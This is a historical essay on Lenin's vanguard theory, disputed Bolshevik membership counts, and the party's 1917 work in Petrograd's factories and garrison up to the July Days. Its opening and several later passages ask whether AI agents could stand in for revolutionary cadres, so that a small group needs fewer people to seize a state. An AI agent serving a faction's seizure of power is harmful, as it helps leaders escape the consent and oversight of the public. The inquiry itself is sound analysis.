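# Lenin's Vanguard Party, the Bolshevik Seizure of Power in 1917, and Whether AI Agents Could Replace Its Cadres

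## Russia in 1917 and the size of the Bolshevik party

The Bolsheviks were a Russian Marxist party, led by Vladimir Lenin, that overthrew the country's government in October 1917 and stayed in power. They began in 1903 as a faction of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party. Lenin wanted a vanguard party, an organisation of the most politically conscious revolutionaries that would lead a wider working-class movement. Such a party relied on cadres, committed and trained members whom it could trust to carry out the tasks it gave them. Writers on political power often cite October 1917 as proof that a small, disciplined group can capture a state.

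The Bolshevik case is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. If a few people were enough to seize power in 1917, fewer might be enough once software did part of their work. That inference depends on how many people the Bolsheviks had and what those people did, and the usual figures for the party's size are less reliable than they look.

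### The fall of the tsar and dual power

In early 1917 Russia was in its third year of war against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The capital, Petrograd (now St Petersburg), had about 2.4 million of the empire's roughly 182 million inhabitants. The 1917 dates below use the Old Style calendar, which Russia kept until February 1918 and which was 13 days behind the Western one.

*Before Lenin* (Blanc, 2017) traces the February Revolution from 23 February, International Women's Day, when women workers in Petrograd went on strike and demanded bread. By the 25th a general strike had paralysed the city. The next day troops fired on the crowds and killed hundreds, but soldiers then began to mutiny, and on the 27th the government lost control of its forces in the capital. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 2 March.

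Two authorities took his place. Liberal politicians from the Duma, the tsarist parliament, formed the Provisional Government. Workers and soldiers elected deputies to the Petrograd Soviet, a council that met in the same palace as the Duma. In Blanc's view, the Soviet could probably have taken full power, but its leaders thought Russia was not ready for a working-class government. They agreed to support the liberals on conditions that included political freedom, a people's militia in place of the police, no reprisals against mutinous soldiers and an elected Constituent Assembly. The agreement did not cover the war or land, the two issues that mattered most to peasant soldiers.

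The Soviet also kept authority over the army. In Order Number 1, issued on 1 March, it told soldiers to follow the government's political instructions only if the Soviet approved them as well. Contemporaries used the term "dual power" for this arrangement, in which ministers held office but the troops deferred to the Soviet. *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, by Alexander Rabinowitch, a historian of the Petrograd Bolsheviks, describes how several regiments joined street protests in April against the government's foreign policy. They ignored their commanding general when he ordered them back to barracks, but stopped when the Soviet's Executive Committee told them to.

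Three socialist parties competed in the soviets. The Socialist Revolutionaries drew their support from peasants, including peasant soldiers. The Mensheviks and Bolsheviks had been the two wings of the old Social Democratic party. The Mensheviks favoured an alliance with the liberals, while the Bolsheviks rejected any such alliance. In June the Bolsheviks were still far behind the other two parties. *Composition of the First All-Russian Congress of Soviets* (Rech’, 1917) lists 285 Socialist Revolutionaries, 248 Mensheviks and 105 Bolsheviks among the 1,090 delegates to the first national congress of soviets.

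Taking part in government hurt the two larger parties. By late September both formally wanted a coalition without the Kadets, the main liberal party, but the historian Mike Haynes recounts that leading figures in both helped the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, form one that included the Kadets. The left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries opposed this course, broke away after October, and shared office with the Bolsheviks for some months.

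The main events up to 1921 run as follows:

- **23 February–2 March 1917.** Strikes and mutiny end the monarchy, and dual power begins.
- **Early April.** Lenin returns from exile.
- **Early July.** The July Days, an armed rising in Petrograd, fail. The government arrests many Bolsheviks, and Lenin hides.
- **26 July–3 August.** The Sixth Party Congress meets in Petrograd.
- **Late August.** General Kornilov tries to impose military rule and fails.
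- **24–26 October.** The Bolsheviks take Petrograd through the Military Revolutionary Committee, a body of the Petrograd Soviet. Lenin forms a government, the Council of People's Commissars, or Sovnarkom.
- **December.** Sovnarkom founds the Cheka, its security police.
- **January 1918.** The Bolsheviks close the elected Constituent Assembly after a single sitting.
- **March 1918.** The party holds its Seventh Congress, mainly to decide on peace with Germany, according to the preface to its minutes, the Institute of Marxism-Leninism's *Седьмой экстренный съезд РКП(б)* (1962).
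- **Mid-1918 to late 1920.** The Red Army fights and wins the main campaigns of the civil war.
- **March 1921.** Troops crush a revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, and the Tenth Party Congress bans factions within the party.

### How many Bolsheviks there were

The best-known membership figures come from Yakov Sverdlov, who ran the party's organisational work. In a speech reproduced by Project 1917, an online collection of documents from that year, he said the party had 80,000 members in April and 200,000 when he spoke. About 41,000 of them were in Petrograd: 36,000 under the party's city committee, 4,000 in a separate Marxist group that was then joining the Bolsheviks, and around 1,000 in the Military Organization, the party's branch for work among soldiers.

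*The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R*, an official Soviet account, places the report at the Sixth Party Congress and gives the same 41,000 for Petrograd but a national total of 240,000. Shishkin (2016), in *РСДРП(б) как лифт социальной мобильности в марте*, a study of the party as a route to social advancement, explains the difference by noting that Sverdlov first said 200,000 and then raised it to 240,000 in the same report.

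The higher total is inflated. The regional figures in the official account add up to 238,500, but they include 26,000 members in the army and navy whom Sverdlov had counted twice, as the Soviet historian V. I. Miller noticed. Some local branches also still combined Bolsheviks and Mensheviks. Six days after Sverdlov spoke, Martyn Latsis reported for the credentials commission a total of about 177,000, based on the delegates' own returns. Shishkin prefers that number, and Sverdlov later gave a similar one. In March 1918, in *Condition of the Bolshevik Party*, he told the next congress that the sixth had represented about 180,000 members.

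Even the wording of the 1917 speech is second-hand, because no stenographer worked at the congress, which met partly in secret. The Institute of Marxism-Leninism's *Sixth Congress of the RSDLP (B)* (2020), an online translation of the Soviet editors' preface to the minutes, explains that a group of Petrograd party workers took notes and compiled them into a manuscript, which has never been found.

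The standard figure for Bolshevik membership in February 1917 is 23,600, usually rounded to 24,000. The statistician Stanislav Strumilin produced it in 1923 by working backwards from a 1922 party census in which members stated when they had joined. Shishkin objects that Strumilin took those dates on trust, and that his own data support no more than 15,200. Miller estimated roughly 10,000 from what was known of the largest local branches. The Stalin-era *History of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (Bolsheviks)* gives 40,000 to 45,000. The lower estimates look sounder because they rest on an attempt to check the evidence. They imply that the party had shrunk badly since 1907, when it had 46,143 members according to the count reported in Cliff's *Lenin 1*.

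| Date | Range of published counts | Shishkin's preferred figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1917 | 10,000–45,000 | At most 15,200 |
| Late April 1917 | 40,000–100,000 | 70,000 |
| Late July 1917 | 177,000–240,000 | 177,000 |
| Late October 1917 | 350,000–400,000 | 350,000 |

The October figures are also somewhat doubtful. Sverdlov told the Central Committee on 29 October that the party had at least 400,000 members. Four months later he told the Seventh Congress that it had "at least 300,000", though he also said that it had grown enormously since the previous summer. Later Soviet historians settled on 350,000, which Miller thought reasonably well founded. It is safe to say that the party grew more than tenfold in eight months, to several hundred thousand members, but any more exact figure is a guess.

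Membership also meant less and less. In the weeks after February, local branches often enrolled whole lists of workers and soldiers at once. The summer congress required newcomers to have two recommendations and the approval of a branch meeting, but Shishkin finds that branches hardly applied the rule. In mid-October a Petrograd party official, Moisei Kharitonov, heard the delegates at one district conference admit that they could not explain how Bolsheviks differed from Socialist Revolutionaries, though they called themselves the best workers in the district. Few of these members were cadres in Lenin's sense. In the provinces it covered, the 1922 census found only 1,085 members who had joined before 1905, and Cliff puts the party's long-serving core at several thousand.

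### Four meanings of "small"

The debate over the party's size is also about what kind of event the October Revolution was. Rabinowitch's 2017 Jacobin essay, *How the Bolsheviks Won*, describes two established interpretations, both of which differ from his own. Soviet historians saw a popular uprising led by a highly disciplined party. Western historians more often saw a military coup by a small, conspiratorial organisation with little popular support.

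Much of the disagreement about whether the party was small arises because "small" can refer to its leaders, the people who acted in October, its members in Petrograd or the party across Russia. The obvious comparisons are with Petrograd's population and its garrison, the troops stationed in and around the city. Rabinowitch estimates the garrison at 215,000 to 300,000 men in February and perhaps 150,000 by the autumn, and warns that published figures vary enormously.

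| Group | Size | Against a garrison of 150,000 | Against a city of 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership (Central Committee) | 21 members and 10 candidates | 1 to about 4,800 soldiers | 1 to about 77,000 residents |
| Activists of October | No firm count; 7,500–15,000 soldiers on the assumption explained below, plus armed workers | 5–10% (assumed) | 0.3–0.6%, soldiers only |
| Petrograd membership | About 41,000 (summer) | Equal to 27% | 1.7% |
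| National party | About 350,000 (October) | More than twice as large | Equal to 15%, though most lived elsewhere |

The leadership was tiny, as it is in most governments. The Sixth Congress elected a Central Committee about three times the size of the previous one.

The activists are the hardest to count. Rabinowitch writes that in September only "a fairly small percentage" of the soldiers in each regiment were politically active, and that these were the men who later took an active part in the overthrow. If 5 to 10 percent were active, which is an assumption for scale and not his estimate, there were between 7,500 and 15,000 such soldiers. Armed factory workers and Kronstadt sailors would add to the number.

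The Provisional Government could also count on only a small force in October, some 10,000 people, most of them military cadets, according to encspb.ru, an online encyclopaedia of St Petersburg. So the great majority of the garrison fought for neither side. A few thousand active men could decide the outcome because well over 100,000 others stayed out of it, and the number of Bolsheviks does not explain why so many stayed out.

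The claim that a few tens of thousands of Bolsheviks took power is therefore about right for Petrograd if it counts all the party's members there, though many of them may have done nothing on the day. It is wrong for Russia as a whole, where the party had hundreds of thousands of members by October and kept recruiting after it took power. The whole party was that small only in February, when it had at most 2,000 members in Petrograd and was in no position to take power.

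The word "disciplined" also needs qualifying. On 2 March the Bolsheviks and their allies put a resolution against the new government to the Petrograd Soviet. Blanc reports that at least 40 Bolshevik delegates were present, but the resolution won only 14 votes, and most of the Bolsheviks voted to recognise the government. Shishkin calls indiscipline the party's Achilles heel, even after months of growth. Rabinowitch argues in his 1976 history of the revolution, according to a summary by the bookseller Powell's, that the party's loose, democratic structure and mass character helped it win over workers and soldiers. If he is right, the Bolsheviks gained from having many members who argued, and a smaller, more obedient party might have done worse.

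### From head counts to functions

To assess what AI agents might replace, it is more useful to list what cadres did than to count them, because a head count gives the same weight to a man who paid his dues and a man who could bring out a regiment. Cadres spoke in factories and barracks, edited newspapers, kept membership lists, carried instructions, won votes in the soviets, commanded armed men, watched opponents, and ran offices. Some of this work required information, such as who belonged to which branch or which unit had orders to move. Other work required persuasion, or people physically present at a bridge or a printing press. Some required trust, either the party's trust that a cadre would act as agreed when nobody was watching, or the trust of the people who were to follow him.

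Most party jobs combined several kinds of work. Cliff quotes a 1913 report on how the party raised money in St Petersburg. Every factory committee appointed a collector, who took dues and newspaper subscriptions from the workers on pay-day, and a controller, who visited the bodies the money was meant for and checked that the right sums had arrived. The work required a list of names and amounts, a person in the workshop at the right hour, some skill at persuading tired people to hand over money, and honesty, which the party checked.

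Substitution, in which an AI agent does a task that a cadre would otherwise have done, would affect these needs unevenly. Software can keep the list and compare the sums, and with electronic payment the collector no longer has to stand in the workshop. Trust is still needed, but in whoever controls the software and the account instead of in the collector.

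## Lenin's theory of the vanguard party

Lenin set out his idea of the party in a pamphlet, *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), when the party barely existed. Russian Marxists, who called themselves Social Democrats, had announced a national party in 1898, but arrests soon reduced it to scattered circles of students and workers. Lenin was living abroad, where he helped edit *Iskra* ("The Spark"), a newspaper that supporters smuggled into Russia. The pamphlet is a polemic against his main opponents, the "Economists", Social Democrats who wanted to concentrate on workers' disputes over pay and conditions. Some of its best-known sentences are harsher than the argument needed.

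### Why trade unions were not enough

Lenin thought the strikes of the 1890s were a great advance on the machine-breaking of earlier decades, because the strikers made definite demands and chose when to strike. But he held that strikes alone could produce only "trade union consciousness", the conviction that workers should form unions, fight their employers and press the government for labour laws. A worker could believe all of that without wanting to overthrow the tsar or abolish capitalism.

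Educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, had developed socialist theory out of philosophy, history and economics. Lenin argued that it therefore had to reach the workers' movement "from without", a phrase he took from Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy. Without this theory, he expected the movement to settle for ideas that suited the employers, because those ideas were older, more fully developed and could be spread through far more channels.

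Later in the pamphlet Lenin used "from without" differently, to mean from outside the economic struggle. A worker learned about his employer from a wage dispute, and perhaps about the police who broke up the strike. He learned little from it about the flogging of peasants, the persecution of religious sects or the treatment of conscripts, and Lenin thought that workers would understand the political system only when they saw how it treated every class. He therefore argued that socialists had to work among all classes. His ideal was "the tribune of the people", who could use any abuse of power, however small, to explain the system behind it. He contrasted this figure with the trade union secretary, who helped workers to bargain. Lenin also argued that a party had to convince the tsar's other opponents by its conduct that it was in the lead, and that calling itself the vanguard was not enough.

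The later meaning is easier to defend, because a well-read worker can supply that kind of knowledge as well as a professor. Lenin acknowledged in one footnote that workers helped create socialist theory when they had the chance to study, and in another that they took to socialism easily. The claim about intellectuals is weaker, because it rests on an appeal to "the history of all countries" that Lenin illustrated mostly with Germany and Britain. Cliff, who sympathises with Lenin, thinks the formula exaggerated the difference between spontaneity and consciousness, and says Lenin later admitted this. At the party's 1903 congress, Lenin said the Economists had gone to one extreme and he had pulled the other way to straighten things out.

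### Police raids and professional revolutionaries

Lenin's case for a secret organisation was a separate argument, based on how the police broke up revolutionary circles. In a typical circle between 1894 and 1901, he wrote, students made contact with workers, gave talks and wrote leaflets. They won sympathy, raised a little money and began to plan a newspaper or a demonstration. The police, who usually knew the leaders from their student days, let the group grow until they had enough evidence, then raided it. They left a few known members free so that a new circle would form around them. An article that Lenin quoted put an inexperienced agitator's working life at four to six months.

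The arrests also meant that each new circle started without the contacts or experience of the last one. In several places, workers had begun to avoid the intellectuals, whose carelessness brought police raids. Lenin proposed an organisation of professional revolutionaries who made revolution their occupation and had trained themselves to evade the political police. He did not mind whether they had started as students or factory workers. He argued that a gifted worker should not spend eleven hours a day at a machine, and that the party should pay his living expenses, move him from place to place to widen his experience, and send him underground in good time.

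A rival socialist journal, *Svoboda*, objected that the police could wipe out "a dozen wise men" more easily than "a hundred fools", so the movement should rest on the masses. Lenin replied that this confused the movement with its organisations. He argued that the police could not arrest a whole movement but could keep destroying the organisations that gave it continuity, and that a dozen trained people were harder to catch than a hundred untrained ones.

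Lenin did not want the whole movement to be secret. He thought trade unions should be as broad as possible and as public as the law allowed, and should admit any worker who saw the need to unite against the employers, socialist or not. He ridiculed the 52-paragraph rules of a St Petersburg workers' organisation, with their factory circles, elections and monthly accounts. He wrote that under the tsar such an apparatus mainly helped the police to find people. He preferred loose bodies without formal membership, in which a small core of experienced workers kept in touch with the revolutionaries. The professionals would centralise the secret work, such as drafting leaflets, making rough plans and appointing leaders for city districts. Reading circles, unions and educational societies would multiply around them, and most of their activities would need no secrecy.

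The same reasoning led Lenin to divide the work into small jobs. More people could do these, including many who would never become revolutionaries, and the police would find it harder to build a serious case against any one of them. Clerks, railway staff and even officials could help without leaving their posts. But somebody had to coordinate the jobs and persuade the helpers that their efforts mattered. Lenin recalled hearing of a factory inspector who passed information to the Social Democrats and complained that he never knew whether it had reached anyone who could use it.

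The jobs Lenin wanted to divide most finely are the natural ones for AI agents to take over, because they require the least from whoever does them. But by his own argument, the division of labour made the people at the centre more important.

### The newspaper as "collective organiser"

A national party needed more than a secret core in one city. In *Where to Begin?* (1901), an article for *Iskra*, Lenin proposed to build one around an all-Russian political newspaper. The paper would spread ideas and also act as "a collective organiser". He compared it to the scaffolding round a building, which lets the builders communicate, divide the work and see what they have achieved together.

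A national paper needed a steady supply of reports and a way to get copies to readers. Both tasks required agents in many towns who stayed in contact and followed political events. This work would teach them to judge what mattered, and it would show the local committees, whose support the plan required, who was reliable. The network of agents would become the skeleton of the party.

To support the plan, Lenin pointed out that local groups in six cities had produced about 30 issues of illegal newspapers in two and a half years, or one issue per city every six months. The groups duplicated each other's work, since each had to maintain its own secret press and distribution, and the police often used one or two issues to make mass arrests. He guessed that the same people, working together, could have brought out 60 or even 100 issues of a single paper.

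L. Nadezhdin, a writer for *Svoboda*, argued that strong local organisations had to come first, and that without them even an excellent national paper would rouse nobody. He thought people would gather more readily around concrete activities such as demonstrations or work among the unemployed. Lenin agreed that local organisations were essential but denied that they could develop in isolation. He argued that if local circles gave, say, a quarter of their forces to a common task, they would learn from one another, and capable organisers could move to wherever the movement needed them. After a raid, he thought, two or three energetic people could connect a town's new circles to the centre within weeks.

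The Economist journal *Rabocheye Dyelo* warned instead that *Iskra*'s editors would become an uncontrolled authority over the party. Lenin answered that committees would follow the plan only if it convinced them. That was true while *Iskra* was one paper among several, but a network that depended on it for news and contacts would give its editors much more power. Within two years the Social Democrats were fighting over who those editors should be.

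### What Lenin expected of cadres

The two works together describe the following jobs.

| Function | What cadres were to do |
|---|---|
| Theory | Study the position of every social class, beyond factory conditions |
| Propaganda | Explain a body of ideas in depth to small groups |
| Agitation | Use a particular abuse to rouse a large audience |
| Reporting | Gather news of factories, local government, the church, the army and state finance |
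| Publishing | Write, print and distribute leaflets and a regular newspaper |
| Organisation | Link local circles, share out work and choose district leaders |
| Finance | Collect money without giving the police a list of contributors |
| Security | Keep members out of police hands and expose provocateurs |
| Training | Find able workers, support them and give them wider experience |
| Direction | Judge the political situation and decide when to attack or hold back |

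These jobs required more than skill. A professional revolutionary had to be devoted, because he gave up ordinary employment for years of hardship and probable arrest. He also needed judgment, because instructions from abroad arrived late and a single night of raids could change the situation.

Lenin demanded mutual trust because the party could not hold elections. He argued that party democracy required publicity and the election of all officers. The German Social Democrats could have both, because they operated in the open and every member could follow a leader's record in the press. Russian revolutionaries had to hide their identities even from most of their supporters, who could hardly vote on people they did not know. Lenin offered strict selection, training and "complete, comradely, mutual confidence among revolutionaries" in place of elections. He expected comrades who knew one another's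 work to hold each other to account, and the organisation to get rid of anyone unworthy.

The case of Roman Malinovsky exposed a weakness in Lenin's reliance on a small circle of trusted revolutionaries. Malinovsky, a metalworker and a gifted speaker, joined the Bolshevik Central Committee in 1912 and led the party's deputies in the Duma while the tsarist police paid him for information. When other socialists accused him in 1914, Lenin defended him. Only the police files opened after the February Revolution proved the accusation. Malinovsky had the skills Lenin asked for and seemed to have the devotion, and the circle that trusted him had no independent way to check his loyalty.

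### The 1903 split and democratic centralism

The party held its Second Congress in Brussels and London in the summer of 1903. Lenin and Julius Martov, a fellow editor of *Iskra*, proposed rival definitions of a member. Both required a member to accept the programme and support the party financially. Lenin's draft also required personal participation in one of the party's organisations, while Martov's required only regular personal assistance under the direction of a party organisation.

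The difference affected many people, such as a sympathetic professor who sheltered fugitives or a worker who helped during strikes but belonged to no committee. Martov wanted them inside the party, because a broad membership would tie it to the working class. Lenin wanted their help but did not want them to vote in the party, because the party could not answer for people it did not control. In *What Is To Be Done?*, he had quoted the German rule with approval, although it was closer to Martov's version. It required members to accept the programme and give the party all possible support, and Lenin thought that it suited a free country.

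Martov won by 28 votes to 22. Five delegates from the Bund (the Jewish workers' organisation) and two allied with the Economists later walked out over other questions, which gave Lenin's supporters a majority. They used it to cut the *Iskra* board from six editors to three, and Martov refused to serve on the new board. The names Bolshevik, from the Russian word for majority, and Menshevik, from the word for minority, come from these votes. But by the end of the year Lenin had left the board, and his opponents controlled the newspaper he had planned as the party's organiser.

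The membership rule mattered less to the split than people later claimed. In 1906, at a congress where Mensheviks had the majority, the reunited party adopted Lenin's wording. The same congress added "democratic centralism" to the party rules, a principle both factions had endorsed the previous winter. Members were to elect the party's leading bodies and debate policy freely, and then all were to carry out the majority's decision.

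The revolution of 1905 had made elections within the party possible by forcing the tsar to concede some political freedom. This fits Lenin's claim that he had opposed such elections because the party needed secrecy. Members still disagreed about how far they could criticize a decision once it was made. The Menshevik-controlled Central Committee wanted to stop members from speaking against congress decisions at public meetings. Lenin, in the minority, replied that criticism should be free everywhere so long as it did not disrupt a definite action, such as a strike or an election campaign. Under his own government, "democratic centralism" came to mean much stricter obedience to higher bodies.

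### The objections of 1904

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish Marxist prominent in the German party, attacked Lenin's scheme in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* (1904). She accepted that Russian socialists needed to unite their scattered circles under central direction. But she objected that Lenin let a central committee appoint and dissolve local committees, which made it the only thinking part of the party and turned everyone else into its instruments. She argued that workers, not committees, had come up with the movement's real advances in the course of the struggle, such as the mass strikes of 1896 and the street demonstrations of 1901, while leaders tended to cling to the methods they already knew. She thought a movement would learn more from its own mistakes than from the cleverest leadership.

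In a reply that Kautsky declined to publish, Lenin said that he had defended rules any party would need, and that Luxemburg had ignored what happened at the congress, where the minority would not accept an election it had lost. This answered her on the congress, but he did not say who would correct a central committee that was wrong. The two disagreed less about how revolts begin than they seemed to. Lenin had written in 1901 that a spontaneous outburst or unforeseen political crisis was more likely to bring down the autocracy than a planned attack, and the events of February 1917 bore this out.

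Leon Trotsky, who had sided with Martov at the congress, made the more famous prediction. In *Our Political Tasks* (1904) he accused Lenin of wanting a party that acted in place of the working class instead of teaching workers to act for themselves. He predicted that the same thing would happen inside the party, where the organisation would replace the members, the Central Committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the Central Committee. His word for this was also "substitution", but he meant that the people whom the party claimed to represent would lose political control, whereas an AI agent that takes over a cadre's task replaces labour. Both could happen together, because leaders who no longer need their members' work have less reason to seek their consent.

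Lenin had anticipated part of Trotsky's charge in 1902. He wrote that centralising secret work did not mean a few professionals would "do the thinking for all", and that the ranks would keep producing new professionals. This was a statement of intent that nothing in his scheme enforced. Still, Trotsky had described a route to dictatorship without showing that the party's rules were enough to cause it, and he joined the Bolsheviks himself in 1917. Any verdict on his prediction has to allow for the civil war and for what happened to elected bodies after the party took power.

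### Conspirators or Social Democrats

For much of the twentieth century, Western textbooks treated *What Is To Be Done?* as the founding document of Soviet dictatorship. On this reading, Lenin distrusted workers and wanted an elite of intellectuals to lead them. The Milestone Documents study guide *Vladimir Lenin* comes close to this view when it states that Lenin considered revolutionary intellectuals the only bearers of true political consciousness. The socialist writer O'Toole complains that the "from without" passages have been a godsend to people who want to portray Lenin this way.

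The historian Lars Lih challenged the textbook view in *Lenin Rediscovered* (2006), a commentary with a new translation. He argues that Lenin was an orthodox Social Democrat who wanted to reproduce the German party as far as Russian conditions allowed. Kautsky had explained that party's purpose as merging socialism with the workers' movement. Lih sees Lenin as confident, even overconfident, about workers and scornful of socialists who failed to keep up with them. In Lih's account, the secrecy was a set of techniques that Russian socialists of all tendencies used to avoid arrest.

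Much of the text supports him. Lenin located the movement's weakness in its leaders' lack of "consciousness and initiative", and its strength in the awakening of the masses. He repeatedly cited the German leaders August Bebel and Wilhelm Liebknecht as examples. But he also named a Russian model, Zemlya i Volya ("Land and Liberty"), a secret revolutionary organisation of the 1870s, and said that in an autocracy a strong party could fairly be called conspiratorial in form. He hoped Russian Bebels would emerge alongside new Zhelyabovs, a reference to Andrei Zhelyabov, who helped organise the assassination of Alexander II in 1881.

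Lih is persuasive about Lenin's aims, and the pamphlet as a whole contradicts the claim that Lenin wanted intellectuals to rule over workers. The textbook view is still partly right about control. Even if his purpose was democratic, Lenin proposed that a small, self-selected group should run the most important work without elections for as long as the police state lasted, and he gave no procedure for ending the arrangement afterwards.

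### A movement without a plan for government

Lenin expected an armed uprising. At the end of the pamphlet, he wrote that the organisation around the newspaper would be ready for everything, from preserving the party's honour in bad times to "preparing for, appointing the time for, and carrying out the nation-wide armed uprising". He thought agents who had followed events across Russia would better judge when to rise, and circles used to working together could respond at the same time.

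Lenin did not explain how revolutionaries would take a capital city. The outcome in 1917 depended on soldiers, but he discussed them mainly in a footnote, where he recommended propaganda among troops and officers and the creation of "military organisations" once the party had people to spare. He was writing before the first soviets formed in 1905, so he did not mention them. In 1917 the party's methods in the factories and barracks drew as much on open politics as on underground work.

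The pamphlet contains even less about government. In 1902 Lenin was interested in government offices as places where a sympathetic clerk might pick up useful information. He took up the problem of administering a state in his writings of 1917.

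## How the Bolsheviks won over factories and soldiers

Between March and September 1917 the Bolsheviks grew from a small minority in the Petrograd Soviet into its leading party, mainly by repeating the same process in one factory and barracks after another. Workers and soldiers had grievances, such as food prices, landlords' control of land in their home villages or orders to leave for the front. Agitators and newspapers tied these grievances to political demands. People who agreed formed party cells, whose members proposed resolutions at mass meetings. A factory or regiment that kept voting for Bolshevik resolutions was likely to eventually elect Bolsheviks to its committee and to the soviet.

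The party chose this slow method because it lacked the support for anything faster. According to Lih's *Back to Nevsky!* (2023), Lenin expected to find the Bolsheviks leading Petrograd's workers when he arrived in April. But most delegates to the Soviet followed the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries, who supported the government. He warned his party not to take power as a minority and told it to win over the soviets by "patient explanation". The Petersburg Committee, which ran the party in the capital, had set similar priorities in March. Its member V. N. Zalezhsky recalled in 1923 that it ruled out immediate street action against the government and put winning over workers and soldiers first. It also planned to organise a workers' militia, press for better conditions and urge peasants to form committees and confiscate land.

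### Newspapers, clubs and meetings

The soldiers of the garrison had a direct personal interest in politics, because the argument about the war affected whether they would be sent to the front. Most were peasants drafted during the war and barely trained, and many had already served at the front. In early March the Soviet made the government promise not to disarm the troops who had joined the revolution or move them out of Petrograd, but by mid-April ministers were planning to send much of the garrison to the front.

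All the large parties eventually set up military branches, but Rabinowitch finds in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* that only the Bolshevik Military Organization was really active among the garrison's troops. Its leaders believed that whoever controlled the garrison controlled Petrograd. They also expected replacement companies to take Bolshevik ideas to the front, and peasant soldiers to spread them in the countryside.

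In March the party had too few trained agitators, and in early April Lenin's return through Germany, Russia's enemy, made it harder to argue against the war. But support grew after the protests against the government's foreign policy later that month, and grew further as the army prepared a new offensive.

On 15 April the Military Organization launched *Soldatskaia Pravda* ("Soldiers' Truth"), a newspaper published every day except Monday. Its circulation quickly reached 50,000. Half the copies went to the front and half to the garrison in and around Petrograd, about one copy for every nine to twelve soldiers there. Its writers, many of them soldiers, used much simpler language than the party's main paper, *Pravda*. They explained how to start fraternising with enemy troops, protested against transfers and the return of strict discipline, and called for land, peace and soviet power. The paper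 also regularly printed letters and resolutions from the front. Rabinowitch thinks these gave a distorted picture, but soldiers who feared a transfer had good reason to read them.

The Military Organization also opened "Club Pravda" in the basement of the Kshesinskaia mansion, the party's headquarters. It described the club as non-party, and the most radical soldiers in the city gathered there. Its rallies for the garrison drew thousands.

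The Bolsheviks' message was simple. *Did the Bolsheviks Advocate Socialist Revolution in 1917?* (Blanc, 2017) finds that from late April, Bolsheviks across Russia repeated in leaflets and speeches that workers and their allies had to break with the propertied classes and take power themselves. They seldom tried to persuade audiences that Russia was ready for socialism. When Mensheviks accused them of wanting to introduce it at once, they replied that the real choice was between working with the bourgeoisie and breaking with it. A soldier who wanted peace could agree with that without holding a view on Marxist theory.

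Factory workers complained of fast-rising prices and feared that owners would close militant factories or move them out of the capital. Since February they had elected factory committees to defend their interests and oversee parts of production. These were the first mass organisations to support the Bolshevik demand for a new government. By July a conference of the committees had voted to transfer all power to the Soviet, according to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1917 (Russian Empire)* (2014), and the Bolsheviks had a majority in the Soviet's Workers' Section. The Mensheviks still had strong support among printers, and the Socialist Revolutionaries among unskilled workers.

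### Cells in the regiments

By mid-May the Military Organization had well over 1,000 members in Petrograd. They made up less than 1 percent of the garrison, but they worked in battalion and even company cells, among the men they wanted to persuade. The cells sent representatives to the central Military Organization, so its leaders had regular contact with the regiments.

The Bolsheviks' success with soldiers varied by unit, and Rabinowitch suggests several reasons. The Sixth Engineer Battalion, where the party did well, had a relatively high share of industrial workers. In the 180th Reserve Infantry Regiment, energetic young officers belonged to the party. Some other regiments were housed in restless factory districts, often close to party headquarters. The Bolsheviks did poorly in cavalry and Cossack units, and in most regiments moderate socialists still controlled the elected soldiers'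 committee.

The party was also strong at the Kronstadt naval base, where many sailors came from the working class and remembered harsh treatment under the tsar. On 16 May the Kronstadt soviet rejected the authority of the Provisional Government. Rabinowitch calls these early gains a mixed blessing, because they tied the party to some of the most impatient people in Russia.

### The July Days

In June these supporters began to push the party further than its leaders wanted. Soldiers who faced transfer pressed the Military Organization to act, and it asked the Central Committee to approve a protest march. A majority led by Lenin agreed and set the march for 10 June, but the national Congress of Soviets intervened and Lenin called it off. After that he urged patience, because he expected the provinces and the troops at the front to oppose an uprising in the capital.

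Two events on 18 June made his advice harder to follow. The Congress of Soviets held its own demonstration, and many marchers carried Bolshevik slogans, which local activists took as proof that the party was strong enough to seize power. The army also began its offensive, and garrison regiments received orders to send large numbers of men and weapons to the front.

The First Machine Gun Regiment was the most rebellious unit in the garrison. *Sub-officer Semashko as a Leader of First Machine-gun Regiment* traces the influence of A. Ya. Semashko, a Bolshevik ensign and popular speaker, on its soldiers. They chose him as their commander, and he remained their informal leader although the appointment was never approved. That summer he began to work with anarchists and argue for an armed rising, which split the regiment's Bolshevik cells. Leaders of the Military Organization helped stop an attempted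 rising on 20 June. Some evidence suggests that two days later they began planning one themselves because they feared losing their followers to the anarchists.

On 3 July, after new transfer orders, the machine-gunners voted to take to the streets. They sent guards to occupy stations and bridges, and messengers to rouse other regiments and the factories. The Bolshevik Raskolnikov, in *Kronstadt and Petrograd in 1917*, recalls that a group of machine-gunners reached the Kronstadt naval base at about two in the afternoon, led by a woman and apparently under anarchist influence. By evening tens of thousands of workers were marching with soldiers to the Tauride Palace, where the Soviet's Executive Committee met. The Kronstadt sailors joined them the next day. The crowds demanded that the Soviet take power, but most of its leaders refused. Street fighting left perhaps 400 people dead or wounded.

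The Bolshevik leadership took charge only in the early hours of 4 July, when soldiers and workers already filled the grounds of its headquarters. It called the action a peaceful, though armed, movement for Soviet power. Support was narrower than the activists had thought. Hardly any troops would defend the government at first, but four guards regiments that had been among the first to mutiny in February ignored the Bolshevik appeals. Several other units dropped out within hours. Neutral regiments then turned against the rising. They had heard that loyal troops were coming from the front, and the government had released documents that purported to show that Lenin was a German agent.

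Historians disagree about what the marchers wanted, according to 1914-1918-online. Richard Pipes sees the march as an early attempt by Lenin to take power with an armed mob. David Mandel argues that the workers meant to put moral pressure on the Soviet and used violence only in self-defence. Rabinowitch rejects the idea of a peaceful protest because the machine-gunners called for the government's overthrow, but he also thinks the Bolshevik organisations were too divided for Lenin to have planned the rising. The Central Committee joined a movement that was already under way, which supports Rabinowitch's view of Lenin's role. Pipes's suspicion still has some basis, since the party left open what it would do if the Soviet refused to take power.

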